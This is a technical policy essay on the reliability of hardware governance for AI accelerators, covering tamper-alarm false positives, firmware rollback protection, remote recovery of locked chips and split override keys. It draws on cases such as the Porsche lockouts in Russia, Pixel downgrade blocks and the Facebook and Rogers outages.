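The right response to a tamper alarm depends on what the enclosure is for. If the aim is to keep data secret, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough to erase the data and keys and make sure people learn of the tampering. For example, each chip could send a frequent "all OK" signal, and somebody would investigate any chip that stopped sending it. If the aim is to stop an owner from using the chip without its rules, the alarm has to disable the chip permanently.

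Researchers have proposed three ways to disable a chip permanently when it detects tampering. Antifuses are tiny links that start out disconnected and connect permanently under a high voltage. A chip could contain thousands or millions of them and work only while they were in the right pattern. Charged capacitors could send a destructive surge through critical components, and would be easier to add to existing designs. The most experimental option is nanothermite, a reactive material on the chip's surface that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits beneath it.

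None of these three can be undone, so the owner needs a new accelerator. Erasing the keys leaves the hardware intact, and in principle the manufacturer could install a new key after examining the chip to make sure that nobody had altered it. That is difficult to establish when the evidence of tampering is an alarm that nobody can explain.

### What IBM tells its customers

IBM's 4769 is a hardware security module, a device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. It is a card that fits inside a server. NIST's *Certificate #4079* records that the module reached Level 4 overall, the highest level in the US government's FIPS 140-2 standard.

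IBM (2021) warns in the card's installation manual that if "tampering or accident" triggers any of its sensors, the card erases its device key and never works again. IBM offers no way to recover the card, so for customers erasing the key is as final as blowing a fuse.

The rest of the manual gives an idea of what might count as an accident. The air around a working card should be between 5 and 40 °C and move over the secure module at 300 feet a minute or more (about 1.5 metres a second). Two coin batteries power the protected memory. Anyone replacing them must first connect a USB cable for backup power, because the card is lost if the power lapses even briefly. IBM recommends shipping the card in its original box with the foam and gel packs, but warns that this doesn't guarantee it will arrive unharmed. The card has no X-ray sensor, so an airport scanner should not set it off.

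Cold is a bigger risk in storage than in transit. A card is rated down to −34 °C when packed for shipping but only to 1 °C in storage, so an unheated warehouse in winter could be too cold. IBM's data sheet for the newer 4770 applies similar limits from the moment of manufacture and says conditions outside them can activate the tamper sensors and permanently disable the card. An older model, the 4764, also had an upper air pressure limit of 1,039 millibars during shipping, which a strong winter high-pressure system can exceed. These limits describe the conditions IBM supports, not the points at which the sensors trip. IBM doesn't publish the trip points, presumably because they would help attackers.

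An accelerator would be harder to keep within such limits. The 4770 uses at most about 23 watts, while Nvidia's B200 can give off 1,200 watts, roughly fifty times as much, so it heats up far faster when a fan or pump stops.

### What the standard requires

FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, has four levels of physical security. According to a summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019), Level 2 requires evidence of tampering, Level 3 requires detection and a response for covers and doors, and Level 4 extends this to an envelope around the whole module. Level 4 also requires built-in protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages, whereas at Level 3 a manufacturer can instead have a laboratory test how the module behaves under them.

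According to AMD's *Physical Security*, these environmental rules are meant to keep a module secure outside its normal range whether the cause is "accidental or induced". The standard therefore gives a manufacturer no reason to distinguish a heatwave from an attack. However, it allows a module that detects abnormal conditions to shut down instead of erasing its keys. A governed accelerator could use this milder response for slow changes, such as a gradual rise in temperature, and reserve the permanent response for signs that are hard to explain innocently, such as a cut mesh.

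Certification tests whether a module resists attack. It sets no limit on how often the module may destroy itself by mistake.

### How many chips false alarms would disable

No manufacturer or standards body seems to have published a false-alarm rate for tamper-responsive modules. IBM's manuals and data sheets don't give one, and neither do the flexHEG reports. Manufacturers probably have some idea of the rate from returned cards, although they may not be able to tell whether an attack or an accident disabled a card.

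Without a measured rate, we can only calculate what different rates would mean. If one accelerator in 100,000 had a false alarm each year, the example fleet of 5 million would lose 50 a year, which would be hardly noticeable. At one in 1,000, it would lose 5,000 a year, or about 14 a day, and a training run on 100,000 accelerators would lose about two a week. That would be an annoyance and an expense, but data centres already have to deal with broken chips.

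Showing that the false-alarm rate is low enough takes a lot of testing. If a trial produces no false alarms, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about three divided by the number of device-years in the trial. Running 10,000 chips for a year without a false alarm would therefore rule out only annual rates above 3 in 10,000, and the example fleet could still lose 1,500 chips a year. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 device-years without a false alarm.

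Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures, holding a tray or even a rack of accelerators, to be quicker to develop than smaller ones. With eight accelerators to an enclosure and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 per enclosure, the example fleet would have 625 alarms a year instead of 5,000, but each would disable eight chips. Nobody could open a sealed rack to replace an accelerator that failed in the ordinary way, so the designers would have to include spares.

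### One hot building

These figures assume that each alarm is independent, but a fault in cooling, power supply or manufacturing can affect thousands of sensors at once. Suppose a cooling failure severe enough to trip every tamper sensor in a building has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening at each site each year. With 500 sites, the example fleet would have one such failure every 20 years on average, and it would destroy 10,000 accelerators. That is an average of 500 a year, ten times the 50 lost to independent alarms at a rate of 1 in 100,000. In most years, the records would show only those 50 losses.

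A power disturbance could have a similar effect on voltage sensors, though a server's power supply should filter out most of it. Aging batteries could also set off alarms on many chips at once, since chips installed together will have batteries of the same age. Battery age matters little while the servers have power, but a long outage or a move to another building would leave the sensors running on thousands of old batteries.

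A badly calibrated batch may be worse, because it isn't confined to one site. If a factory set the temperature threshold ten degrees too low on 1 per cent of the fleet, those 50,000 accelerators would pass their tests and run normally until the first hot week, when many of them would destroy themselves. Independent false alarms, at a rate of 1 in 100,000 chips a year, would take a thousand years to disable 50,000. Testing a sample from each batch close to its operating limits should find the error, though a few chips would be lost.

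### Letting the sensors vote

Engineers often deal with unreliable sensors by fitting three and acting only when at least two trip. If each sensor independently has a probability p of a false trip in a year, and a tripped sensor stays tripped, the chance that at least two trip falsely in that year is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 3p² when p is small. If p is one in 1,000, the chance is about three in a million.

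Voting also makes a system more likely to miss a real attack. If each sensor has a probability q of missing an attack, a system that responds to any of three sensors misses it only when all three do, which has probability q³. A two-of-three vote misses it when at least two do, which has probability 3q² − 2q³. The table uses invented values of p = 1 in 1,000 and q = 1 in 10.

| What sets off the alarm | False alarms a year in the example fleet | Attacks missed |
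|---|---|---|
| A single sensor | 5,000 | 10% |
| Any one of three sensors | About 15,000 | 0.1% |
| At least two of three sensors | About 15 | 2.8% |

On these numbers, voting gives fewer false alarms and misses fewer attacks than a single sensor, but it misses 28 times as many attacks as a system that responds to any sensor. Petrie and Aarne favour a network in which any sensor can trigger the response alone, so that an attacker has no single part to disable. However, each added sensor increases the chance of a false alarm. If a hundred sensors each have a false-trip rate of 1 in 100,000, the chip's rate is about 1 in 1,000.

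The vote also needs three sensors that can all detect the same attack. A drill that cuts the mesh may not affect the temperature or radiation readings, so a vote among different kinds of sensor would miss it. But three sensors of the same kind are likely to trip falsely together. If 5 per cent of false trips came from something that affected all three sensors, the example fleet would lose about 260 chips a year instead of 15. In an overheated building, all three temperature sensors would correctly detect the heat, so voting would not prevent the false alarm.

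### The Porsches that would not start

Hundreds of Porsches in Russia stopped working in late November 2025 after their factory-fitted alarm units lost their satellite connection. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) reports that engines shut down and fuel stopped flowing. The dealership group Rolf said any model could lock itself.

The cause is disputed. A Rolf representative said somebody might have disabled the cars deliberately but gave no evidence, according to The Independent. Ynetnews' *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert* reports that the system mistook a loss of reception for an attempted theft. Porsche said that it was not responsible for the country-specific version of the system in the Russian cars, and that other markets were unaffected, according to heise's *Porsche in Russia*. Sabotage and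 a false alarm could both be true, since somebody could have interrupted the signal on purpose.

The same type of system had locked cars by mistake before. Porsche's *Various Vehicles with 3G VTS* (2022), a bulletin for American workshops, describes cars from model years 2013 to 2019 that would not start because the tracking unit had malfunctioned. The fault was permanent unless a workshop intervened. Technicians had to check that the owner's tracking subscription was inactive, or ask Vodafone to suspend it, then set the immobiliser to ignore the tracking unit and remove the unit. A later bulletin, Porsche (2023), describes tracking units that got stuck trying to reach a 3G network that was no longer running. It concerns lost connections rather than locked engines, but it shows how an outside change can affect every device of one type.

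In Russia, some owners got their cars going by disconnecting the battery for up to ten hours, and Rolf reset or removed the alarm units. These repairs worked because the lockdown had damaged nothing and the owners could reach the part responsible. They had to manage without Porsche, which had suspended its business in Russia in 2022. Owners of governed chips could also lose support if the manufacturer left their country, but an enclosure that let them remove the tamper circuit would not protect against tampering.

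### When somebody wants the alarm to go off

Making a tamper response more sensitive and destructive protects the rules better, but it also makes the response more useful to a saboteur who only wants the chips out of service. The saboteur, who might be a rival state, an extortionist or a disgruntled employee, needs to set off just one sensor, while someone trying to steal a key has to get past all of them undetected.

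The separate tamper circuit that Petrie and colleagues propose should prevent remote commands from setting off a false alarm, but a faulty update could still set one off indirectly. Software controls a data centre's cooling and power, and firmware sets the chips' voltages and clock speeds. A firmware update that let an accelerator overheat could trip the circuit's temperature sensor, and a fleet-wide update could do this in every building. A simple hardware cut-off that switched off the accelerator at a temperature well below the tamper threshold would remove much of this risk.

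People with physical access are harder to guard against because shippers, technicians and building staff all handle the chips or their surroundings, and a self-contained circuit cannot detect their intentions. The usual protections are guards, cameras and careful records of who had the hardware.

Isolation also prevents remote repair. If the authority learned that a batch had the wrong temperature threshold, it couldn't send those chips a correction, because any channel that could raise the threshold would let an attacker do the same. It could only ask the owners to keep the chips cool until someone replaced them.

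*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) urges caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Joint approval works for a ruleset or a licence, but not for a tamper response that has to finish within milliseconds. The parties would instead have to agree in advance on the thresholds that trigger the response and accept the resulting mistakes. The paper also lists tamper-proof server enclosures as needing more research.

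An agreement that only verifies how chips are used could avoid automatic destruction. Petrie and Aarne think enclosures that only show evidence of tampering would probably be faster and simpler to build, and tampering with a large share of a data centre's chips would be hard to hide from inspectors. A false alarm would then lead to an inspection instead of destroying an accelerator. At one false alarm per 1,000 chips a year, the example fleet would need about 14 inspections a day.

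## Rollback protection and the need to undo a bad update

Fuses that destroy an accelerator after tampering are still a proposal, but many chips already use fuses to record the oldest firmware version they may run. This form of rollback protection stops people from reinstalling old software with known flaws, but it can also stop them from going back to the last version that worked.

### How a version counter works

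A signature stays valid even after the firmware it covers turns out to be unsafe. If a publisher signs version 25, then finds a security hole and fixes it in version 26, version 25 will still pass the signature check. The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, defines a rollback attack as one in which somebody gives a device older files than those it has already received, and the device has no way to detect that they are obsolete. The owner of a governed chip might want an older version even if it had no security hole, because its rules were looser.

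The defence resembles the generation numbers in Secure Boot. The chip refuses any signed file whose version number is below a stored minimum, which software can raise but not lower. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes how this works in systems built around Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips, including GPUs. The project's founding companies are AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). Aarne and Petrie suggest that a flexHEG design might use Caliptra directly.

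A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so a fuse counter can't use ordinary binary numbers. In binary, 25 is 11001 and 26 is 11010. Counting from 25 to 26 requires resetting the last digit to 0, and a chip that can only change 0s to 1s would end up with 11011, which is 27. Caliptra's counters instead use one fuse per step, so a count of 25 is stored as 25 blown fuses. If the power fails while the chip is blowing a fuse, the count can't fall, and the chip finishes blowing that fuse the next time it starts.

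A counter like this eventually runs out. Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* describes one with 255 steps, while CHIPS Alliance gives 32 as an example. If a governed chip received a new ruleset every month and each one raised the counter, 32 steps would last less than three years. After that, the chip would still enforce the highest value, but it could no longer block any later version that proved to be flawed.

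Suppose that ruleset 25 works, ruleset 26 wrongly blocks all training, and every chip raised its counter to 26 when it installed the update. Ruleset 25 is still validly signed and may still be in the chip's memory, but the chip rejects it. An owner would load the same file whether they wanted to repair a mistake or escape a rule.

A typing error in a release's version number can also cause trouble, as it can in a licence. The Update Framework describes a deliberate version of this, a "fast-forward attack", in which somebody inflates a version number so that later updates look like rollbacks. Caliptra's optional manifest for individual components has a partial safeguard. The chip rejects a manifest that sets a minimum version above the manifest's own, such as a release numbered 26 with a minimum of 62. The chip also rejects any number too high for its counter, so a chip with a 32-step counter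 would refuse a release whose version and minimum were both 62. But if someone mistyped both as 29, that chip would accept them, and the publisher would have to number every later release 29 or higher.

### Separating the release number from the security version

One way to keep bad updates reversible is to give each release two numbers. In *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, a design document for Arm's security firmware, Ban proposes a security counter that is independent of the release number and goes up only when a release fixes a security flaw. Releases 24, 25 and 26 could then all have security version 7, so a device could move freely between them.

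A publisher can also delay raising the minimum. In CHIPS Alliance's example, a release with security version 10 sets a minimum of only 7, so the device can still go back to versions 7, 8 and 9. The publisher raises the minimum in a later release, once it is confident that nobody will need to go back. Until then, an attacker can use the older versions too.

This would work well on a governed chip for updates that fix ordinary bugs or loosen a rule. It would help much less when a rule gets stricter, because an owner could escape the new rule by returning to the old ruleset. The authority would have to treat every stricter rule as a security fix and promptly raise the minimum allowed version, but stricter rules are also the most likely to block legitimate work by mistake.

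### Two slots and a delayed counter

Another approach is to keep the old version until the new one has proved that it works. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* describes this for phones with two storage areas, called slots, each holding a complete copy of the system. Ban recommends the same delay for Arm devices that can revert to an earlier version, and notes that it may require a second restart. On a governed chip, the sequence could go like this:

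1. The chip runs version 25 from slot A, and its counter is at 25.
2. The chip downloads version 26 into slot B and checks its signatures and version number.
3. The chip restarts from slot B on a trial basis. The counter stays at 25.
4. If version 26 crashes, the boot loader returns to slot A.
5. If version 26 passes a health check, the chip marks slot B as successful.
6. At the next restart, the boot loader finds this mark and raises the counter to 26.
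7. The chip copies version 26 into slot A, so that it has two usable copies again.

A power cut during the download or the trial does little harm, because version 25 is intact and the counter still allows it. A power cut between steps 6 and 7 is dangerous, because slot A still contains version 25, which the counter now blocks. The chip can start from slot B, but if that copy is damaged or fails later, neither slot will work. Android's specification requires a device with no valid slot to enter a repair mode, which the manufacturer designs.

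Swapping steps 6 and 7 would close this gap. For systems that allow a return to an earlier version, the Android Open Source Project recommends setting the stored minimum to the highest value that still lets every bootable slot start. The counter would then stay at 25 until version 26 was in both slots. To do this, the boot loader has to check both slots at every start, which can slow booting.

A faulty health check can leave the chip stuck even if the power never fails. If the check confirms only that the guarantee processor starts and responds to messages, a ruleset that blocks all training would pass, and the chip would raise its counter and lose the ability to return to the earlier version. A better check would run a sample of permitted jobs, including a short training run. It would still miss a fault that appeared weeks later, such as a counter overflow.

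The check could also wrongly reject a healthy version. The chip would then keep returning to version 25 and would lock when that version expired. An owner who preferred the old rules could deliberately keep the chip on version 25 by cutting the power during every trial, but only until that version expired.

Caliptra's designers instead prioritized stopping hacked firmware from raising the minimum version. Only the permanent start-up code can blow the version fuses, and it does so before any updatable firmware runs. A release with a higher minimum can therefore permanently block the chip from running versions below that minimum before the release itself has run even once. A publisher who wants a trial period has to keep the old minimum in the first release and raise it in a second. On a governed chip, the approvers would have to sign both releases.

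### Phones that could not go back

Google's Pixel phones have two slots, and some of these phones can get stuck between steps 6 and 7. Droid Life reports that a May 2025 update raised the minimum boot-loader version on Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 phones, and 9to5Google quotes a warning about a similar change for the Pixel 10 series in May 2026.

Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* explains that after the update, the inactive slot still contains an old boot loader. If the owner then installs a build that won't start, the phone automatically tries the inactive slot, whose boot loader is no longer allowed, and becomes unbootable. Google tells people who install builds by hand to do the equivalent of step 7 themselves, by installing the full update again after the first successful start so that both slots have a bootable copy.

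Android Authority's *Pixel 10's May update blocks Android downgrades, recovery issues remain unresolved* (2026) reports complaints that phones stuck in certain deep recovery states cannot be repaired without signed tools that only Google's own teams have.

OnePlus owners had a similar problem in January 2026. Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) passed on reports that new software for several models, including the OnePlus 13 and 15, blew a fuse in the phone as soon as it was installed. An owner who then installed older software could reportedly brick the phone and need a new motherboard. OnePlus had also reportedly withdrawn its official downgrade files for the OnePlus 13, but anyone who had saved a copy could still brick an updated phone by installing it.

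Eight days after that report, OnePlus said it had "temporarily paused" downgrades to improve security and would restore them in its next routine update. Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026) adds that owners of bricked phones had to contact customer support. OnePlus didn't explain how it would restore downgrades on phones with a blown fuse. It could sign the old software again with a higher security version.

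These cases mostly involve enthusiasts who install software by hand, and nobody seems to have counted the phones affected. They show that the timing of the version check matters, because a phone that checks only at start-up may already have overwritten its working software. Caliptra's specification also calls for a check before installation, so a forbidden downgrade should fail while the working version is still in place.

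### Reissuing the old version under a higher number

Uptane, a standard for updating the computers in cars, has a procedure for going back to an earlier software version. Its Image repository holds the software and signs the metadata with offline keys, while its Director repository uses online keys to tell each car what to install. The signed metadata for each piece of software includes a release counter, and the car rejects any version whose counter is lower than that of the version already installed.

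A carmaker could make rollbacks easy by never raising the release counters, since the car accepts software whose counter equals that of the installed version. Uptane advises against this because an attacker who broke into the Director could install any compatible old version. It recommends raising the counter whenever a return to older software would be dangerous. If the carmaker later needs that older software, it gives it a higher counter and signs the new details with the offline keys. Uptane describes this process as more cumbersome.

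The authority governing a chip could similarly reissue ruleset 25 as ruleset 27. Those rules would already have worked in the field, so this should be safer than writing a correction in a hurry. But if ruleset 26 had closed a loophole, ruleset 27 would reopen it. The authority would also have to check that the old rules still worked with any firmware that had changed since.

The approvers would have to sign the reissued ruleset, and under Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration all of them would have to, so undoing the mistake would take at least as long as reconvening them. The authority could shorten the review by keeping the version number separate from the contents, as Uptane does. Each approver could then confirm that only the number had changed by comparing the hash of the reissued contents with the hash of the contents it had signed before.

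The approvers could also agree to let a majority reissue the contents of an old ruleset, since they all accepted those rules once. Aarne and Petrie already propose a lower threshold for extending the life of a current ruleset. But a majority could use a supposed fault as an excuse to bring back looser rules over the others' objections.

### Signing the way back in advance

The approvers could avoid the wait by signing a copy of the last good ruleset in advance. When they signed ruleset 26, they would also sign a copy of ruleset 25, numbered 27 and with a short validity period. If ruleset 26 turned out to be faulty, chips could load the copy at once, and their counters would accept it. The corrected ruleset would be number 28. This works only if the guarantee processor can still load a new file.

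The obvious objection is that an owner could load the copy to escape the new rule, even if ruleset 26 worked perfectly. Two weeks would be long enough for a large training run. If 100,000 accelerators each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, they complete about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 14 days, which is five times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

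However, owners may already be able to put off a new rule for longer than that. Petrie and Aarne point out that a chip that needs a new licence only every three months could go that long without installing an update. Suppose ruleset 25 expires on 31 March and the approvers issue ruleset 26 on 1 March. An owner who dislikes the new rules can wait until the end of the month to install them. If the last-good copy also expires on 31 March, it gives the owner no extra time under the old rules.

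Aarne and Petrie warn that if chips allow rollbacks, an owner could prove that it had installed the latest rules and then secretly go back to the old ones. But if chips block rollbacks, a state could delay an update until its rivals had installed it, and would then be the only one still able to break the new rules.

The authority could reduce the risk of misuse by keeping the last-good copy to itself until it had confirmed a fault. Releasing the copy would then take one decision instead of a new round of signatures. Someone could still steal it, but the expiry date would limit the damage. The authority would have to fix that date in advance, because if the two weeks started when a chip loaded the copy, owners could save it for later.

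A copy that expires quickly is also less useful. If a fault in ruleset 26 appeared in April, a copy that had expired on 31 March would not help. But each extra day of validity would give owners another day to try to avoid the new rules. The approvers could set the validity period separately for each update. They might allow several weeks after a routine change, but sign no copy at all when the update closes a loophole that owners are already exploiting. In that case, a mistake in the new ruleset would last until they could sign a correction.

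## Recovering chips that have locked themselves

After the approvers sign a correction, the chips still have to load it. A guarantee processor that crashes every time it starts can't use the ordinary update channel, so the correction has to arrive by another route, which engineers call out-of-band recovery. Servers already have such a route, and it could probably work for governed accelerators too, as long as no ruleset can break it.

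### Protect, detect, recover

The standard guide to this kind of repair is Special Publication 800-193 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), finalised in 2018. Its public draft, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), recommends that a device should protect its firmware and critical settings from unauthorised changes, detect any corruption that happens anyway, and recover to a sound state. Each of these functions depends on a root of trust, a piece of code or circuitry that has to work correctly because nothing else can check it. The recovery code and the recovery image should have their own protection, separate from the running firmware, so that damage to one leaves the other intact.

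The hard part of recovering a governed chip is detecting the fault. A device usually detects corruption by checking a hash or a signature, and a faulty ruleset from the real authority passes both checks. A watchdog timer, which raises an alarm when a program stops responding, would catch a ruleset that crashes the guarantee processor. Neither method catches a ruleset that loads properly and forbids all training, so a person has to start the recovery in that case. Regenscheid recommends that administrators be able to force a recovery. The administrator of a governed chip works for its owner, but giving them this ability is safe as long as the accelerator stays off during recovery and the owner can't choose what the chip loads.

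Another of the draft's options, which some devices already use, is to accept firmware without the usual signature check if somebody at the machine presses a button or moves a jumper. Malware can't do this, but the owner of a governed chip could, so the option would not be safe. Every repair image would need the approvers' signatures, even in an emergency.

### How a repair could reach a locked accelerator

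Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that runs beside the main processor. It has its own firmware and usually its own network connection, and it keeps working when the main processor is off or has crashed. Administrators use it to restart servers, read temperatures and install firmware. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, has a common framework for managing accelerators through standard interfaces. In August 2025, *Firmware Recovery Protocols* (Joseph, 2025) told developers of the open-source BMC software OpenBMC that devices such as GPUs already support recovery when a normal firmware update is impossible.

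Antmicro's *Recovery flow* describes the Open Compute Project's recovery interface step by step for one chip component. With the signature check that NIST requires and the two-stage process that Joseph describes, a repair could go like this:

1. The accelerator's permanent start-up code finds that the guarantee processor's firmware won't run, and sets a status register to "recovery mode".
2. The BMC reads the register over a simple management bus, separate from the accelerator's main data connections.
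3. The BMC fetches a repair image from the management network and tells the accelerator how large it is.
4. The BMC sends the image in pieces, pausing whenever the accelerator's buffer is full.
5. The start-up code checks the signatures and the version number.
6. The BMC sends a command to activate the image, and the accelerator starts it.
7. This first image is small. It gets the normal update protocol running, and the BMC then sends the full firmware.
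8. The guarantee processor loads a corrected ruleset and, if necessary, obtains a new licence.

The BMC only delivers the files. The accelerator checks them itself, so a hacked BMC could withhold a repair but couldn't forge one.

For this to work, no ruleset may alter the start-up code, the public keys that check repair images, the connection to the BMC or the instructions for finding a repair. Regenscheid's draft similarly says that a device must not rely on its own stored policies to recover its critical data, because those policies may themselves be the problem. It suggests a fixed sequence instead, such as trying the last good copy, then an older one, then a remote one, then the factory defaults. If a ruleset could change who may sign repairs, one that listed the wrong keys would make the chip reject the repair it needed. Storing the public keys permanently in hardware avoids this, but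 nobody could then replace them if the matching private keys were stolen.

The authority also has to withdraw the faulty ruleset before repairs begin. Otherwise a chip may recover, download the same file and crash again. The draft warns of a similar loop, in which a device restores the firmware version that an attacker has just exploited.

BMCs can fail too. Lenovo's *BMC Recovery* describes a BMC that loads a recovery image when its main firmware is damaged or won't start. Its settings include the address of the server that holds the image. A BMC failure would be much more serious under one of the flexHEG proposals. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a replacement for an accelerator's management controller could act as the guarantee processor, which would add governance to existing hardware quickly. A ruleset that crashed this controller would also disable the repair channel, unless the server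 had a second controller that could restore the first.

### Microsoft's remote repair for PCs

Microsoft has built something similar for PCs since the CrowdStrike outage, when technicians had to delete a file by hand on one machine after another. Its Quick Machine Recovery became generally available in July 2025, as Campus Technology's *Microsoft Updates Windows 11 with Faster Recovery, Redesigned Restart Screen* (2025) reports. A PC that repeatedly fails to start switches to a separate recovery environment, connects to the internet and searches Windows Update for a fix. If it finds one, it installs it and restarts. If the PC still won't start, it repeats the process.

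Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* calls this a best-effort feature. It supports only wired networks and Wi-Fi with an ordinary password. The online search is on by default for home PCs but off for PCs that an organisation manages, the kind CrowdStrike's customers mostly had. Microsoft also warned that Intune, its service for managing company PCs, would not apply the relevant settings until a fix expected in March 2026.

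The service can't help until Microsoft has found the cause and published a repair. Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, notes that it doesn't return a PC to an earlier version, and that people will probably still have to deal with some PCs individually because of disk encryption. Microsoft has since added a tool that does return a PC to a previous state, which Vargas (2026) announced in June in *Point-in-time restore for Windows 11 is now generally available*. Harper (2026), in *Windows 11 Adds Cloud Rebuild To Rescue Bricked Computers*, reports that a further option was in a preview update in November. No outage as large as the one in July 2024 seems to have tested any of these tools.

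Accelerators should be easier to reach than laptops because they sit in a few hundred buildings with wired management networks. But rollback protection would rule out unrestricted point-in-time restore.

### When the repair route fails too

On 4 October 2021, Facebook disappeared from the internet for about six hours. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command to assess capacity on the backbone, the private network that links Facebook's data centres, and accidentally disconnected all of them. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's domain-name servers, which other computers use to find its services, were designed to stop advertising themselves if they couldn't reach the data centres. This is sensible when one server loses its connection, but this time they all lost it at once.

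Facebook had an out-of-band network for such emergencies, but it was also down, and the loss of domain names broke many of the internal tools its engineers would have used. The company had to send people to the data centres, where they needed time to get through the physical security and then to work on routers that Facebook had deliberately made hard to modify, even with physical access. Facebook said afterwards that the everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. An authority over governed chips would probably make the same choice, and its enclosures would be harder to get into than a router.

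Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, had a longer outage on 8 July 2022. During an upgrade, its staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core of its network. The excess information overwhelmed the core routers, which crashed, and more than 12 million customers lost service, many of them for about a day. Consultants who investigated for the Canadian regulator found that the network Rogers used to manage its equipment depended on the core that had failed. Staff also used Rogers phones and internet connections, so they struggled to contact each other, and the company sent out SIM cards from rival networks. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. It had at first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its assessment software lowered the rating after the early phases went well.

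A governed fleet could have several hidden dependencies of this kind. The server that stores repair images might log its users in through a cloud service that runs in the locked data centres. The approvers might be able to sign only from an office whose network is down. Engineers may also rely on AI models to find the fault, and a fleet-wide lockdown could make those models unavailable. The simplest way to find such dependencies is to switch off part of the fleet and its normal network, then try to repair it.

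### Override keys

An override key, also called a break-glass key, can lift a lockdown in an emergency. Giving it to one person would be dangerous, since that person could lose it, sell it or give in to threats.

One solution is to split the key, using a scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979. To let any three of five holders recover a key, a program draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, then gives each holder a different point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can find the key. Two holders learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a parabola through their two points. (Real versions use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.) But when the holders combine their points, the complete key exists on one computer, where somebody could copy it. The signature counting in the flexHEG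 design avoids this because the approvers never combine their keys.

An override should also work only on particular chips and for a limited time. Hillier and Zhang, both of Nvidia, describe a comparable arrangement in an Open Compute Project specification. Under it, owners can choose to lock a device so that it runs only firmware they have signed. The owner can remove the lock by signing a random number that the device has just generated, and that signature will not work on another device or at a later time. The manufacturer has a separate override for repairs, in case the owner has made a mistake or lost the key. Manufacturers can let owners disable this override, but nobody may then be able to unlock the device.

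Five approvers can't sign 5 million random numbers by hand, but they could sign one list of serial numbers with an expiry date. A program would hash each serial number, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remained for the approvers to sign. Each chip could use the signed hash and 23 others to confirm that it was on the list, because 23 rounds of pairing are enough for 8.4 million chips. Unlike a signature on a random number, the signed list would work more than once, so the chip would need a reliable clock to enforce the expiry date.

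Public logging would make a secret override difficult. Some web browsers already reject a website's certificate unless it comes with proof that it was submitted to public logs. A chip could similarly refuse an override that no log had recorded. A log would then have to be running during the emergency, so the chip should accept proof from any of several independent logs.

### The internet's key ceremonies

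The best-known example of a carefully shared key is the one that protects the root zone, the top level of the internet's domain-name system. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, keeps the key in hardware security modules at two sites, in California and Virginia. It normally holds a live-broadcast ceremony four times a year to sign the working keys for a later quarter. Each site has seven outside volunteers, and at least three must take part before anyone can use the key. Seven other people each hold part of what ICANN would need to restore an encrypted backup, and any five of them would be enough.

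In February 2020, staff preparing for a ceremony in California found that the lock on one safe had jammed. A locksmith had to drill the safe open, and the ceremony took place four days late. The delay did no harm, because ICANN had already signed the working keys it needed until the end of March.

The pandemic caused a bigger problem before the next ceremony because volunteers couldn't travel. Some of them sent their safe-deposit keys to ICANN's staff, who opened the boxes on camera. The ceremony also produced nine months of signatures instead of three, in case the following one was delayed.

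Renewing a ruleset weeks before it expires would give a governed fleet the same kind of margin. An override is needed only after the chips have stopped, so its holders would have to be able to sign within hours, from more than one place. They would also need practice. Facebook's earlier drills, in which it took whole regions offline, helped it restart in 2021 without overloading its power systems, but it had never rehearsed losing its backbone network.

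### Signers and technicians

Suppose each of five approvers can be reached in an emergency with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability of reaching all five is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent, so an override that needs every signature would be unavailable in about two emergencies out of five. The probability of reaching at least three is 10 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> × 0.1<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.9<sup>4</sup> × 0.1 + 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 99 per cent, so an override that needs only three signatures would be unavailable in fewer than one in a hundred. A pandemic or a telecoms failure could make several people unreachable together, so the three-signature version would probably fail more often than this.

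If remote repair fails, technicians have to visit the servers. At 15 minutes each, the 625,000 servers in the example fleet would take 156,250 hours of work. Split among 2,000 technicians, four at each site, this is about 78 hours each, or nearly ten eight-hour shifts. Remote repair could save most of this time even if it didn't work on every server. If the BMCs repaired 99 per cent of the servers, the same technicians could finish the other 6,250 in less than an hour, provided the failures were spread evenly across the sites.

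### Is an override a way round the rule?

Any override that can unlock an honest owner's chip could also unlock one that the authority had locked for good reason. A thief might steal enough keys, or a government might pressure the key holders in its territory. These risks are serious, and they are the main argument for having no override.

However, the approvers can already free the chips by signing an ordinary ruleset that permits everything, so an override that needs the same signatures gives them little extra power. An override adds more risk if fewer people can use it or if its use gets less scrutiny, and how much more depends on what it can do.

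CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol* provides two ways to recover from the ownership locks that Hillier and Zhang describe. If a locked device detects a damaged ownership record, the BMC can supply a backup copy. The device accepts the copy only if it matches the device's current key, and the lock stays in place. Alternatively, the BMC can deliver the manufacturer's signed answer to a random challenge. The device then blows a fuse, clears the record and returns to a state with no owner.

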